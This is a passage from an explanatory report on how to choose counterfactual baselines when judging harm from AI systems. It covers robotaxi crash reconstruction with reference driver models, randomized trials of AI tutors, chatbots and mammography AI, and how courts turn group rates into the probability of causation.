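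Waymo also designed its test to compare performance across groups of similar scenarios. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical to beat the model in every variation, and they acknowledge that applying it to some scenarios takes expert judgment. Those judgments can average out over hundreds of simulations, but a single questionable one can determine the result when reconstructing one crash.

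### The models in UN Regulation 157

United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping, contains two reference driver models. Authorities can use them to judge whether a "competent and careful" human could have prevented a crash, such as when another vehicle cuts in from the next lane. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) describe both models and test them against real people in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*.

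Both models can brake, but neither can steer. One uses fixed delays. It does nothing until the other vehicle has moved more than 0.375 meters from the center of its lane. It then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and it brakes only if the vehicles are less than two seconds from colliding. The other, called the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts where both vehicles are heading and brakes in proportion to the danger, gently while a risk is developing and harder when a crash is imminent.

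Olleja and colleagues took 38 near-crashes from a study that had recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 American volunteers. In each, another vehicle had cut in sharply and the volunteer had braked to avoid it. The researchers reconstructed the vehicles' movements from video and radar, then removed the volunteer's braking so that the car continued at a constant speed. Without the braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash. They then simulated the events again with each model controlling the volunteer's car.

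| | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Typical timing compared with the volunteer (median) | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The fixed-delay model crashed when the other vehicle moved across quickly, because its delays stay the same however urgent the danger. In five events, the Fuzzy Safety Model braked more than two seconds before the volunteer did. It once braked for a vehicle two lanes away.

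The comparison may favor the volunteers, because near-crashes are by definition events that people survived. The effect is probably small, since only three of the 685 events from which the researchers drew their sample were crashes. Two thirds of the volunteers were under 35, and the researchers suspect that they drove no better than average, so a model of a careful driver should have done at least as well as they did.

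A reviewer who relied on the fixed-delay model might clear an automated vehicle that hit somebody most drivers would have avoided, while one who relied on the Fuzzy Safety Model might blame the vehicle for a crash that even a careful driver could not have prevented.

These models cover vehicles on highways, so nobody should use them to judge what happened on 24th Street. Still, applying their fixed delays here shows how much the choice of model matters. At 17 mph, a driver who takes 1.15 seconds to start braking travels 8.7 meters in that time. With only 5.1 meters of warning, that driver would hit the girl at 17 mph, and the robotaxi would compare even better with a human driver than Waymo said.

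### A reference driver that can anticipate

In June 2026, Waymo and Delft University of Technology published a newer model, which Waymo calls ReD (Reference Driver). *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The model continually predicts what the other vehicle might do, initially assuming that other drivers follow the rules. It also keeps a running total of how badly events are going for its current plan, which the researchers treat as a measure of surprise. When that total reaches a threshold, rather than after a fixed reaction time, the model compares a limited number of new plans and picks the best. A good plan avoids a collision, or at least softens it, without needless swerving, harsh braking or loss of speed.

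In one simulation, the car in front brakes suddenly. The model takes 0.6 seconds to perceive this and another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to change its plan. Moving a foot to the brake takes 0.2 seconds more, so the model's car starts to slow 1.4 seconds after the danger begins. In a more urgent situation, surprise builds up faster and the model responds sooner, as people do.

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match human behavior in two kinds of conflict, then tested it on a third without further changes. It reproduced some human failures as well as successes. When an oncoming car drifted straight toward the driver, most people in a driving simulator crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of its runs. When it could evaluate ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52%. A reviewer who uses ReD should therefore find out how much planning ability its operator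 gave it.

Waymo says ReD can also represent how a competent driver anticipates a risk and stays out of the conflict, which is the ability Koopman found missing. A reviewer could start the model at the stop sign where the robotaxi turned onto 24th Street, give it the queue, the crossing guard and the children, and see how fast the modeled driver is going when it reaches the Suburban.

It is too early to put much trust in the answer. Schumann and colleagues tested three conflicts, all between vehicles, and in each the model had to respond to a danger that had already begun. They also expected the value the model places on gathering information to matter little in their tests. On 24th Street it could matter a lot, because slowing down or moving over gives a driver more time and a better angle to see who is behind an SUV. Before anyone uses ReD to judge a school drop-off, researchers should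 compare its approach speeds with those of real drivers passing schools.

### Choosing the branch point

Whether a crash looks avoidable depends on the branch point, the moment when the counterfactual departs from what happened. Almost any crash looks avoidable if the branch point is early enough that the car could have stayed in the depot, and unavoidable if it is too late for braking or steering to help. A reviewer therefore needs a reason for choosing the branch point that doesn't depend on the result it gives.

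The best guide is the fault that somebody alleges, just as the alleged breach sets the baseline in a negligence claim.

| Complaint | Branch point | What the alternative changes |
|---|---|---|
| The car braked too late or too gently | The girl comes into view | Reaction time and braking |
| The car drove too fast for the surroundings | The queue and the children come into view | Approach speed and position in the lane |
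| The car should have left by another street | The stop sign outside the school | Route |
| Waymo should have kept its cars away from schools at drop-off | The company's decision about where to operate | Whether the car was there at all |

Waymo has answered only the first complaint. It assumed that the hypothetical human driver would have been travelling at the same speed as the robotaxi, so the comparison could not have shown that the speed was wrong.

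The last complaint concerns a decision that people at the company had months to think about. Koopman argues that Waymo's trouble with school buses was reason enough to stay away from schools. His case has become somewhat stronger since. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA is now examining whether Waymo's software fix for the problem worked, because most of the violations came after the company said it had finished installing the fix. But this robotaxi had just taken somebody to the school, so staying away would have meant refusing the trip. A reviewer would have to ask how that passenger would have traveled instead, and whether a parent's car would have been any safer on the same street.

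For a complaint about speed, the alternative should begin when the driver first had information that justified more caution. The robotaxi could not have known about this girl while the Suburban hid her. A careful driver would have slowed because a child might run out, but would not have stopped to wait for a child who was still out of sight.

The reviewer then has to decide how fast the careful driver would have gone, without working backward from the speed that would have saved the girl. Koopman doesn't give a number, and the 10 mph in the calculation is an assumption. The reviewer could get a better figure by showing driving instructors the robotaxi's video, stopping it before the girl appears, and asking each what speed they would choose. The school's surveillance camera may also show how fast other northbound drivers passed the queue that morning.

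Those other drivers would provide the matched-human baseline, and they may well have been faster than the robotaxi. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, William Riggs of the University of San Francisco said that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones. Under the assumptions used here, someone driving at 25 mph would have hit the girl before touching the brakes. The robotaxi could therefore easily compare well with the drivers who actually use 24th Street but badly with a careful driver.

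The robotaxi was also going 8 mph below the limit when the girl appeared. It may have slowed because of the children, or it may still have been accelerating after its turn. Its logs should show its target speed. If that was 25 mph, the car had not adjusted its speed for the school.

### What other people would have done

An earlier branch point also changes when the car meets everyone else. Suppose three cars start 40 meters from where the girl crosses, and she always comes out at the same moment. The car going 17 mph is then 5 meters away. The one going 10 mph is nearly 20 meters away and has plenty of time to stop. But the one going 25 mph passed about a second before she came out, so by this reasoning speeding would also have saved her.

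Courts have long disregarded that kind of luck. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899), a streetcar was exceeding the speed limit when the wind blew a tree onto it. The borough argued that at a lawful speed the streetcar would not yet have reached the tree. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court replied that the speed had only brought the car to that spot at that moment, which no one could have foreseen, and that the tree might also have hit a slower car.

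A fairer method keeps the distance the same, so that the girl appears 5.1 meters in front of every car. This tests whether a lower speed helps a driver cope with a child who steps out. The reviewer could also let her emerge at many different moments and count how often each car hits her. That takes more work, but it includes the advantage of driving slowly without giving the speeding driver credit for a coincidence.

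The reviewer also has to decide how people would have reacted to the change. Olleja and colleagues made each vehicle that cut in finish its recorded maneuver, whatever the car behind it did. Schumann and colleagues likewise assumed that the other vehicle would not respond. This assumption is usually reasonable over one or two seconds, since few people can notice a difference and act on it in that time. If the alternative begins only when the girl is already running, the reviewer should hold her path fixed.

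Over ten seconds, the same assumption can produce nonsense. A robotaxi driving slowly past the queue might have caught the girl's attention or prompted her parent to call her back. It might also have encouraged her to run, if she thought the car was letting her cross. The reviewer should assume that people respond if they would have had the time and a reason to, and should base the response on evidence about how children behave near slow cars. If no such evidence exists, it is better to report the result with her path fixed and say in which direction a response might change it.

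*A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles' Riskiness* (Zanardi, Censi and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for replaying a recorded drive in which other road users either follow their original paths or behave as a model predicts. Their behaviour is then made gradually worse, for instance by distracting them for longer, until a collision becomes likely. The safety margin is the smallest change that makes a collision likely. The method can find dangerous driving before anybody gets hurt, such as when a robotaxi often passes schools with almost no margin but no child has yet run into the road.

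### Reporting the uncertainty

Waymo estimated that a human driver would have hit the girl at "approximately 14 mph" and gave no range. Small changes in the assumptions change this estimate substantially. A human who reacts in 0.3 seconds would hit her at about 10 mph, and one who reacts in 0.7 seconds would hit her at 17 mph. If the reaction time stays at 0.5 seconds but the estimated warning distance is off by a meter in either direction, the impact speed could be anywhere from 11 to 16 mph.

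A reviewer should first check that the reconstruction reproduces what happened. If a simulation of the robotaxi doesn't hit the girl at about 6 mph, it shouldn't be used to predict what another driver would have done. The report should then separate what investigators measured, such as the approach speed, from what they estimated or assumed, and identify any assumption that could reverse the finding. For the complaint about speed, the speed at which a careful driver would have approached matters much more than a tenth-of-a-second change in the human's reaction time.

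An average can hide the differences in outcome that matter most. Suppose that of 100 careful drivers, 45 would have passed the queue at 10 mph and stopped in time, 35 would have passed it at 15 mph and hit the girl at 10 mph, and 20 would have passed it at 17 mph and hit her at 14 mph. Their average impact speed, counting a miss as zero, is about 6 mph, which makes the robotaxi look typical. But 45 of the drivers miss her, and the other 55 all hit her harder than the robotaxi did.

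A careful driver would have had a 45% chance of avoiding her and a 55% chance of hurting her more. The 45% is the probability of necessity, and it depends entirely on the invented mix of speeds, so a reviewer should collect real speeds.

Some models also give a different answer each time they run, because they include randomness. Schumann and colleagues ran each set of conditions between 32 and 96 times. A company that ran such a model repeatedly could publish only the run that suited it, so the report should include every run.

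Outsiders without a vehicle's software can still work out a range for what the vehicle would have done. Zanardi and colleagues suggest simulating the vehicle once with no reaction and once with the best possible reaction. If another company's robotaxi had been in Waymo's place at 17 mph, the range would run from an impact at 17 mph to no impact, since a car that braked instantly would stop in 4.1 meters. That range is too wide to be much use for this collision. In a collision where even an instant reaction would have been too late, the simulations would show that the software's reactions weren't to blame, without anyone seeing the code.

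### When the company under review supplies the model

Waymo built the reference driver, chose the branch point, entered the data and announced the result. Zanardi and colleagues observed in 2023 that manufacturers were doing most safety assessments of automated vehicles themselves, with little or no outside evaluation. Waymo's role doesn't make the 14 mph figure wrong. Its engineers know their car best, and they published the details of NIEON years before the collision, so they can't have designed the model to excuse it.

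Peer review covers less than Waymo's announcement might suggest. Journal reviewers can judge whether a model describes human reactions sensibly, but they did not check how far away the girl was when Waymo's simulation began or whether it should have begun earlier.

The company also writes the first account of the event, and that account can fix the branch point before anyone has discussed it. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces the narrative that Waymo sent to the regulator, with the place names removed. The narrative covers the stopped vehicles, the SUV, the girl emerging and the hard braking, but leaves out the crossing guard and the other children, who are the reason to think that a careful driver would have slowed. Even the stopped vehicles are open to interpretation. NHTSA wrote in its opening document that the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, while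 the NTSB describes the Suburban as part of a queue at a stop sign. Double-parked cars outside a school are a stronger sign than a queue that children are getting out.

Video would help resolve this. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release it, including footage of what the girl was doing before she emerged. Koopman expects that NHTSA will see the video but the public will not. The company may have good reasons for withholding footage of an injured child, but it could still let anyone repeat the calculation by blurring her face or publishing the distances and speeds instead.

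Waymo has released the research code for ReD, which makes some independent checks easier. The license allows noncommercial uses such as research, teaching and scientific publication, but it may not cover a paid expert witness for the girl's family or an insurer deciding whether to dispute a claim. Four of the seven people who wrote the paper behind the model work for Waymo, so tests by researchers with no connection to the company would be especially valuable.

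An investigator can still use a company's model safely by choosing the branch points, the assumptions and the range of approach speeds, writing them down before anyone runs the simulation, and asking for every result. A second team would repeat the work with a different model. Waymo is a party to the NTSB's investigation, so it can contribute technical knowledge while the agency determines the probable cause. The NTSB already has footage from both the car and the school, so it can start the comparison at an earlier point in the event than Waymo did.

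## Measuring the difference with a control group

In a randomized trial, researchers can observe what happens without the AI system, whereas in a crash reconstruction they have to calculate what another driver would have done. They randomly assign people to use the system or go without it, and the group without it, called the control group, provides the baseline. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike on average in health, income, motivation and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure.

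*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies by Jing Liu of the University of Maryland that show what random assignment adds. In the first, schools in Deer Valley, Arizona, gave 6,000 middle schoolers access to an AI math tutor called Goblins. Students who solved at least two problems a week with it did better on the year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. The gap was 0.11 standard deviations, or the difference between the middle of the class and about the 54th percentile. But students who practice more may be keener on math, and might have done as well without Goblins. In the second study, Liu randomly chose which professors would add an AI assistant to their courses, so students' keenness did not affect who got access.

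### Choosing the control

Drug researchers have long used *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), a guideline from ICH, an international body through which drug regulators and companies agree on common rules. The guideline describes five kinds of control group, and each has a counterpart for AI.

| Control group | AI counterpart | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
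| No treatment | People without the tool, who do whatever they normally would | The tool's whole effect, including the effect of knowing that one has it |
| Placebo | A similar chatbot without the feature under test, such as one that chats pleasantly but uses no therapy techniques | The effect of that feature |
| Different dose | The same tool with tighter limits on its use | Whether more use does more good or more harm |
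| Active treatment | A nurse, a tutor or another established service | Whether the AI does better or worse than that service |
| External or historical | Earlier users, or figures from another study | The tool's effect mixed with everything else that differed |

A control group that receives no treatment gives the no-AI baseline, and one served by nurses or tutors gives the professional baseline. No trial can supply the ideal-agent baseline, because nobody can recruit ideal agents, but a trial could use the best system on the market as a substitute.

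Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, compared three levels of access to an AI tutor among 334 university students preparing for an exam. One group had only the textbook, one could use the tutor after reading alone for a while, and one could use it throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and unrestricted access worked better than restricted access. Without the restricted group, the researchers could not have tested the common worry that students learn less if they can ask an AI straight away.

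ICH considers historical controls usable only in unusual circumstances, such as when an illness runs a predictable course. A company that reports how much better its users felt after a month relies on a historical control. People often look for help when they feel worst, so many would have improved anyway.

In a drug trial, identical pills keep patients and doctors from knowing who gets the real drug. This is rarely possible in AI trials, because people know whether they have a chatbot. ICH warns that people who know they are receiving a treatment may report better results because they expect them. It recommends having the outcome assessed by someone who doesn't know which group each person is in. That works well for an exam or a blood clot, but less well for mood, which researchers usually measure by asking the person.

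### Waiting lists

In many psychotherapy trials, the control group goes on a waiting list and gets the treatment when the trial ends. A therapy usually looks better against a waiting list than against an active control, in which somebody listens to the patients, sets them tasks and asks how they are getting on. This does some good itself, which leaves less for the new therapy to add.

Waiting may also make people worse. Someone who expects therapy in two months has little reason to look for help elsewhere, and may answer the questionnaires more negatively out of disappointment at being put on the waiting list. *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials* (Furukawa et al., 2014) combined trials of cognitive behavioral therapy for depression and found that people on waiting lists did worse than people who received no treatment. A waiting list can therefore make even the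 no-AI baseline look worse than it is.

*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) compared a therapy chatbot called Therabot with a waiting list. The trial recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot, with daily prompts for four weeks, while the others waited. Symptoms improved more with Therabot for all three conditions. Among the people with depression, scores on a 27-point scale fell by about 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list.

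Therabot's users improved by 6.1 points, 3.5 more than the waiting list. Someone who looked only at the users would credit Therabot with all 6.1. If a third group had received the same daily prompts to use an ordinary self-help app and had improved by 5 points, Therabot's advantage over that app would be 1.1 points. If a fourth group had seen therapists and improved by 7 points, Therabot would have left its users 0.9 points worse off than therapy would have, even though the chatbot and its users were the same.

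Users also reported a bond with Therabot similar to the one patients form with ordinary therapists. But the trial had no group treated by therapists, so that comparison uses an external control.

The trial tested the chatbot with staff supervising it. The staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate chatbot responses, some of which gave medical advice. A company that released a similar chatbot without supervision could not assume its users would do as well.

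### Deciding how much worse is acceptable

A trial with an active control often aims to show that the AI is no worse than the service it would replace. Researchers call this a non-inferiority trial. They can't prove that two services are exactly equal, because every trial leaves some uncertainty, so they choose in advance the largest shortfall they would tolerate. This is the margin. The AI passes if

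upper confidence limit of (harm rate with AI − harm rate with control) < margin

A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening measured the difference AI made. Gommers and colleagues reported its full results in The Lancet in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, an AI system scored each scan for risk, and in most cases a single radiologist then read it with the system's help. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the control group, with no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

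Detecting more cancers doesn't prove that women are better off, because some of those cancers would never have harmed them. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which include cancers the radiologists missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the true effect could have been a modest increase.

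This result shows that AI-supported reading is non-inferior if the margin is 20%, but not if it is 10%. Accepting the 20% margin means tolerating a risk of up to about 35 additional interval cancers for every 100,000 women screened. No statistical method can determine whether saving nearly half of the radiologists' reading time justifies that risk, so whoever sets the margin is judging how much harm is acceptable.

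The choice of control matters here too. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the Swedish control group received more careful screening than most American women do. The trial tested radiologists working with AI, so it can't show what would happen if a hospital let the AI read scans alone.

ICH requires the margin to be no larger than the smallest benefit that the established treatment reliably has over a placebo, because otherwise a useless product could pass. In practice the margin should usually be smaller still, so that the new treatment keeps a good part of the benefit.

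*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutoring with two controls. Its 2,383 participants took practice tests for the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam. Between two tests, each participant spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor on a video call, or educational videos unrelated to the exam. The AI tutors raised scores by 6.15 percentage points more than the videos did, but by 0.58 points less than the human tutors did. The hour with an AI tutor was therefore a clear benefit compared with the videos and a slight, uncertain loss compared with a human tutor.

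Northcutt and colleagues counted AI and human tutoring as equivalent if the difference was within 4.09 points in either direction, a margin in line with earlier research in other fields. Human tutoring beat the videos by roughly 6.7 points, so an AI tutor could have lost about 60% of that benefit and still been within the margin. However, the confidence interval ruled out a loss of more than 2.18 points, or about a third of the benefit. The researchers could not establish equivalence for the verbal questions alone. A student who can't afford $75 an hour for a tutor might accept a loss of a third from an AI that costs a few cents, but a student who already has a good tutor might not.

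The group that watched videos also made it possible to check whether the human tutoring worked. If the human tutors had done no better than the videos, matching them wouldn't have shown that the AI helped, because both kinds of tutoring might have failed. ICH calls a trial's ability to tell effective treatments from ineffective ones its assay sensitivity. It lists depression and anxiety among the conditions for which effective drugs often fail to beat a placebo, even in well-run trials. A trial that compared a therapy chatbot only with an established treatment would therefore have no sound basis for its margin, and would need a third group that received a placebo or no treatment.

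### Two trials of AI tutors

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor built into the practice website Khan Academy, in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial math sessions. That gave them 28 grades with the program and 25 without. The program raised math scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move an average student up about three percentiles.

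The control grades continued with their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the 18 schools already included some practice software. The trial therefore measures what the whole program adds to ordinary remedial teaching, and it can't isolate the contribution of the AI tutor. Isolating the tutor's contribution would have required a group that used Khan Academy with Khanmigo switched off.

Oreopoulos and Low say that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy without AI, but that comparison relies on estimates from other research, which did not randomly assign students. This external control is weaker evidence than the rest of the study, though the message records make the similarity believable. The median student sent Khanmigo no messages on two thirds of the days they practiced, and wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

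A trial at the University of Maryland found that an AI assistant harmed students' performance and engagement. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, studied 2,379 students taught by 30 instructors in the fall of 2025. Half of the instructors added the assistant to their courses. Among sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Participation in online coursework fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Another version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports that grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations across all the courses, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

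Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant. If they accounted for the whole drop of 0.29 standard deviations, they would have had to lose about 1.9 standard deviations on average, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. An effect that large is hard to believe, since many of them opened the assistant only once.

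If the effect is real, most of it must have come about in some other way. Perhaps instructors changed how they taught once their students had the assistant. The lottery may also have put more of the harsh graders in one group. Random assignment evens out differences between instructors only when there are many of them, and 30 is too few, however many students each one teaches. The trial is decent evidence that grades were lower in the classes with the assistant, but it does little to show that the assistant's answers harmed anyone's learning.

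Other trials with no-AI controls have found benefits. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic under supervision. Those with access to AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and the gain was still there a week later. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), a trial of 7,200 students, instructors built AI tools for their own classes and learning improved. The tools in these trials differed at least as much as the controls did, so anyone reporting that "AI tutors" help or harm students should specify which tutor the students used and how much they used it.

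### What trials leave out

Trials are usually too small to detect rare harms. If none of 105 people who use a chatbot suffers a particular injury, the true risk could still be almost 3%, according to a rule of thumb that divides three by the number of people. If a chatbot doubled the risk of some injury from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, researchers would need roughly 235,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the increase. Among 100 million users, that increase would mean 10,000 more people injured. Finding such harms takes incident reports and the records of very large numbers of users.

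The baseline can also change during a study. A control group changes along with the rest of the world, so the comparison stays fair while the trial lasts, but the result may soon be out of date. The product can change too, as it did in January 2026, during the last months of the Tennessee trial, when Khan Academy set Khanmigo to open by default when students started an exercise. The researchers detected no change in how much students used it, but a bigger update could have made the trial's result an average of the effects of two different products.

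People in the control group may use other AI tools. Suppose a chatbot raises the share of people who relapse into depression from 10% to 20%. If half of the control group uses a similar chatbot, 15% of that group will relapse, and the trial will show an increase of five percentage points instead of ten.

In a non-inferiority trial, this kind of mixing helps the company, because a harmful product passes more easily when the two groups look alike. Careless research has the same effect. ICH lists several faults that shrink the difference between groups, including patients skipping their treatment or getting other treatment outside the trial.

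A controlled trial also can't show which injured users would have escaped injury without the AI, and a court needs to know this about a single claimant.

### Specifying the comparison in advance

Researchers can avoid much of this confusion by saying exactly what they mean to measure. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the American edition of another ICH guideline, calls this the estimand, a precise description of the effect that a trial is meant to estimate. Researchers should settle it before they design the trial. In the invented case of the man with the clot, researchers studying the health assistant could proceed as follows.

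1. Describe both conditions, for example the current version of the assistant, including any staff who monitor it, and a telephone line staffed by nurses.
2. Define the population, such as all adults who ask about leg pain, or only those without a regular doctor.
3. Choose the outcome and when to measure it, such as serious injury within 30 days, as judged by a doctor who doesn't know which service the patient used.
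4. List the events that could complicate the comparison, such as a user switching to another chatbot, and decide how to handle each one.
5. Choose the summary figure, such as the difference in injuries per 1,000 people, and set the margin if the aim is to show non-inferiority.
6. Publish the plan before the trial starts, including how the analysis will test its main assumptions.

The fourth step, deciding how to handle users who switch, is the hardest. The guideline calls complications like switching "intercurrent events" and describes five ways to handle them, each suited to a different question about those users.

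| Strategy | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy | What happens to people who get the assistant, whatever they do afterwards? |
| Hypothetical | What would have happened if no other chatbot had been available? |
| Composite | How many people are injured or give up on the assistant? |
| While on treatment | How many people are injured before they switch? |
| Principal stratum | What is the effect on people who would not switch, whichever service they were given? |

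How researchers count injuries after people switch services can change which service looks safer. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. In the nurse line's group, 40 people are seriously injured, all while using the line. In the assistant's group, 30 are injured while using the assistant and 15 after switching to another chatbot. Under the treatment policy strategy, which counts all these injuries, the assistant leads to five more injuries than the nurse line. If researchers count only injuries that occur while people are using their assigned service, the assistant leads to ten fewer. The second figure makes the assistant look safer than it is if people switched because it was serving them badly.

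The Tennessee trial also produced two estimates of the program's effect. The gain of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations is the effect of assigning students to the program, including those who improved enough to leave the remedial sessions and then stopped practicing. Oreopoulos and Low kept these students in the analysis because dropping them would have removed many of those the program had helped most. Oreopoulos and Low also estimated that a full year of active participation would raise scores by 0.14 standard deviations. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, writes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that he wants to "anchor on" 0.14. That estimate is reasonable for a student who will take part all year, but a school district deciding whether to adopt the program should use the smaller one, because some of its students will also leave the sessions early.

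## Turning the comparison into a finding on liability

An experiment produces rates of harm for groups, but a court usually has to decide about one person who has already been hurt. The probability of necessity connects the group rates to the individual case. It is the chance that the person's harm would not have occurred under the baseline. In a civil case, the claimant normally has to show that causation is more likely than not, so this probability has to be above 50%.

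### From group rates to one injury

Group rates rarely fix the probability of necessity, but they do limit it. Let p₁ be the rate of harm among people who used the AI and p₀ the rate under the baseline. Suppose also that the comparison is unconfounded, meaning that the AI's users would have come to harm at the rate p₀ if they had been in the baseline situation instead. Random assignment achieves this. The probability of necessity (PN) then lies between two limits, as Tian and Pearl showed in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013):

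max(0, (p₁ − p₀)/p₁) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁)

The lower limit comes from counting. Suppose 12 people in 10,000 come to harm with the AI and five would have come to harm under the baseline. At most five of the 12 would have come to harm anyway, so at least seven, or 58%, would have avoided harm under the baseline.

The upper limit depends on how many people would have escaped harm under the baseline. When harm is rare, nearly everyone would have escaped it, so the limit is 1, which doesn't help a court. The limit is useful only when harm is common. If 60% of patients die with an AI-guided treatment and 70% would have died under the baseline, then 30% would have lived under the baseline, so it could have saved at most half of the 60% who died.

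In an invented example, an AI health service handles 10,000 consultations, each with a different patient, and 12 of the patients come to serious harm.

| Baseline | Serious harm per 10,000 | Relative risk with the AI | PN is at least | PN is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 0.6 | 0% | 100% |
| Matched human | 10 | 1.2 | 17% | 100% |
| Professional | 5 | 2.4 | 58% | 100% |
| Ideal agent | 1 | 12 | 92% | 100% |

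Every row covers the same service and the same 12 injured patients, but the professional and ideal-agent baselines are the only ones under which the group rates are enough to show that an injury was more likely than not avoidable.

The service may have harmed some people even though it reduced the number who came to harm from 20, in the no-AI row, to 12. The rates don't show whether those 12 would also have come to harm without it. Both columns below fit the figures.

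| Patients per 10,000 | If the AI harms nobody | If the AI harms as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Come to harm with or without the AI | 12 | 0 |
| Come to harm only with the AI | 0 | 12 |
| Come to harm only without the AI | 8 | 20 |
| Escape harm either way | 9,980 | 9,968 |

In the right-hand column, the AI protects all 20 people who would otherwise have been harmed and injures 12 others who would have been fine without it. A larger trial would not settle which column is correct, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the AI.

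Knowing more about the patients can narrow the range. Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, give an example in which a treatment cuts the overall rate of harm from 45% to 25%, yet at least 60% of the treated people who came to harm would have escaped it untreated. The treatment raises the rate of harm from 10% to 40% in half of the population and lowers it from 80% to 10% in the other half. Of 1,000 treated people, 250 come to harm, including 200 in the half whose risk it raises. Only 50 people in that half would have come to harm untreated, so the treatment accounts for at least 150 of the 250 cases.

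The health service's figures could hide a similar pattern. Suppose 2,000 of its patients had just taken a long flight. Nine of them came to harm, but only two would have without the AI, because most would have called a clinic. Among the other 8,000, the AI reduced the number harmed from 18 to three. For an injured traveler, the probability of necessity under the no-AI baseline is then at least 78%, although the same calculation for all patients gives a minimum of zero. Claimants should therefore ask for the rates among people like themselves. A court should also ask how many groups the claimants' lawyers tried, because anyone who divides the data often enough will find a group that did badly by chance.

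Records of ordinary use can add to what a trial shows. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a patient who died after choosing to take a drug. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 people died with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it, so the probability of necessity is at least 12.5%. Outside the trial, two of 1,000 people who chose the drug died, compared with 28 of 1,000 who didn't take it. At the trial's rate of 14 per 1,000, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The people who died without taking it account for all 28 of those deaths, so both drug users who died would have lived without it, and the probability of necessity is 100%. Tian and Pearl admit they contrived the numbers, but a company that has run a trial of its chatbot often holds usage records too, and a court should ask for both.

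### The doubling-of-risk rule

The lower limit can also be written as 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, so it passes 50% when the relative risk passes 2. American courts have used this threshold for decades in cases about drugs, radiation and toxic chemicals. In *Cook v. United States* (1982), a case about whether a swine flu vaccine had caused a paralyzing nerve disease, a federal court reasoned that if vaccination more than doubled the risk, the vaccine had more likely than not caused any given case among vaccinated people. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* lists many similar rulings.

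The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2011), a guide for American judges, describes courts that let a jury find causation when the relative risk is above 2, meaning the risk has more than doubled. It says some courts require that figure while others accept less. A federal court in California required it in 2004, in litigation over silicone breast implants. The manual's fourth edition came out on 31 December 2025, according to the law firm Dechert, and Schachtman Law's *The 4th Reference Manual’s Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* found that much of the epidemiology chapter had carried over.

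It is reasonable to treat a doubled risk as enough if the comparison is unconfounded and the claimant is typical of the people in the study, but it is a mistake to require one, because the formula gives only a minimum probability of causation. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision, explains that a relative risk below 2 does not by itself show whether causation is more or less likely than not. Tian and Pearl found that the minimum is exact only if the exposure never prevents the harm. That may be true of asbestos and cancer, but it is rarely true of an AI health service, which will catch some illnesses that people would have missed. Like the treatment that saved 400 patients and killed 200, the service can hurt many people while its overall record looks good.

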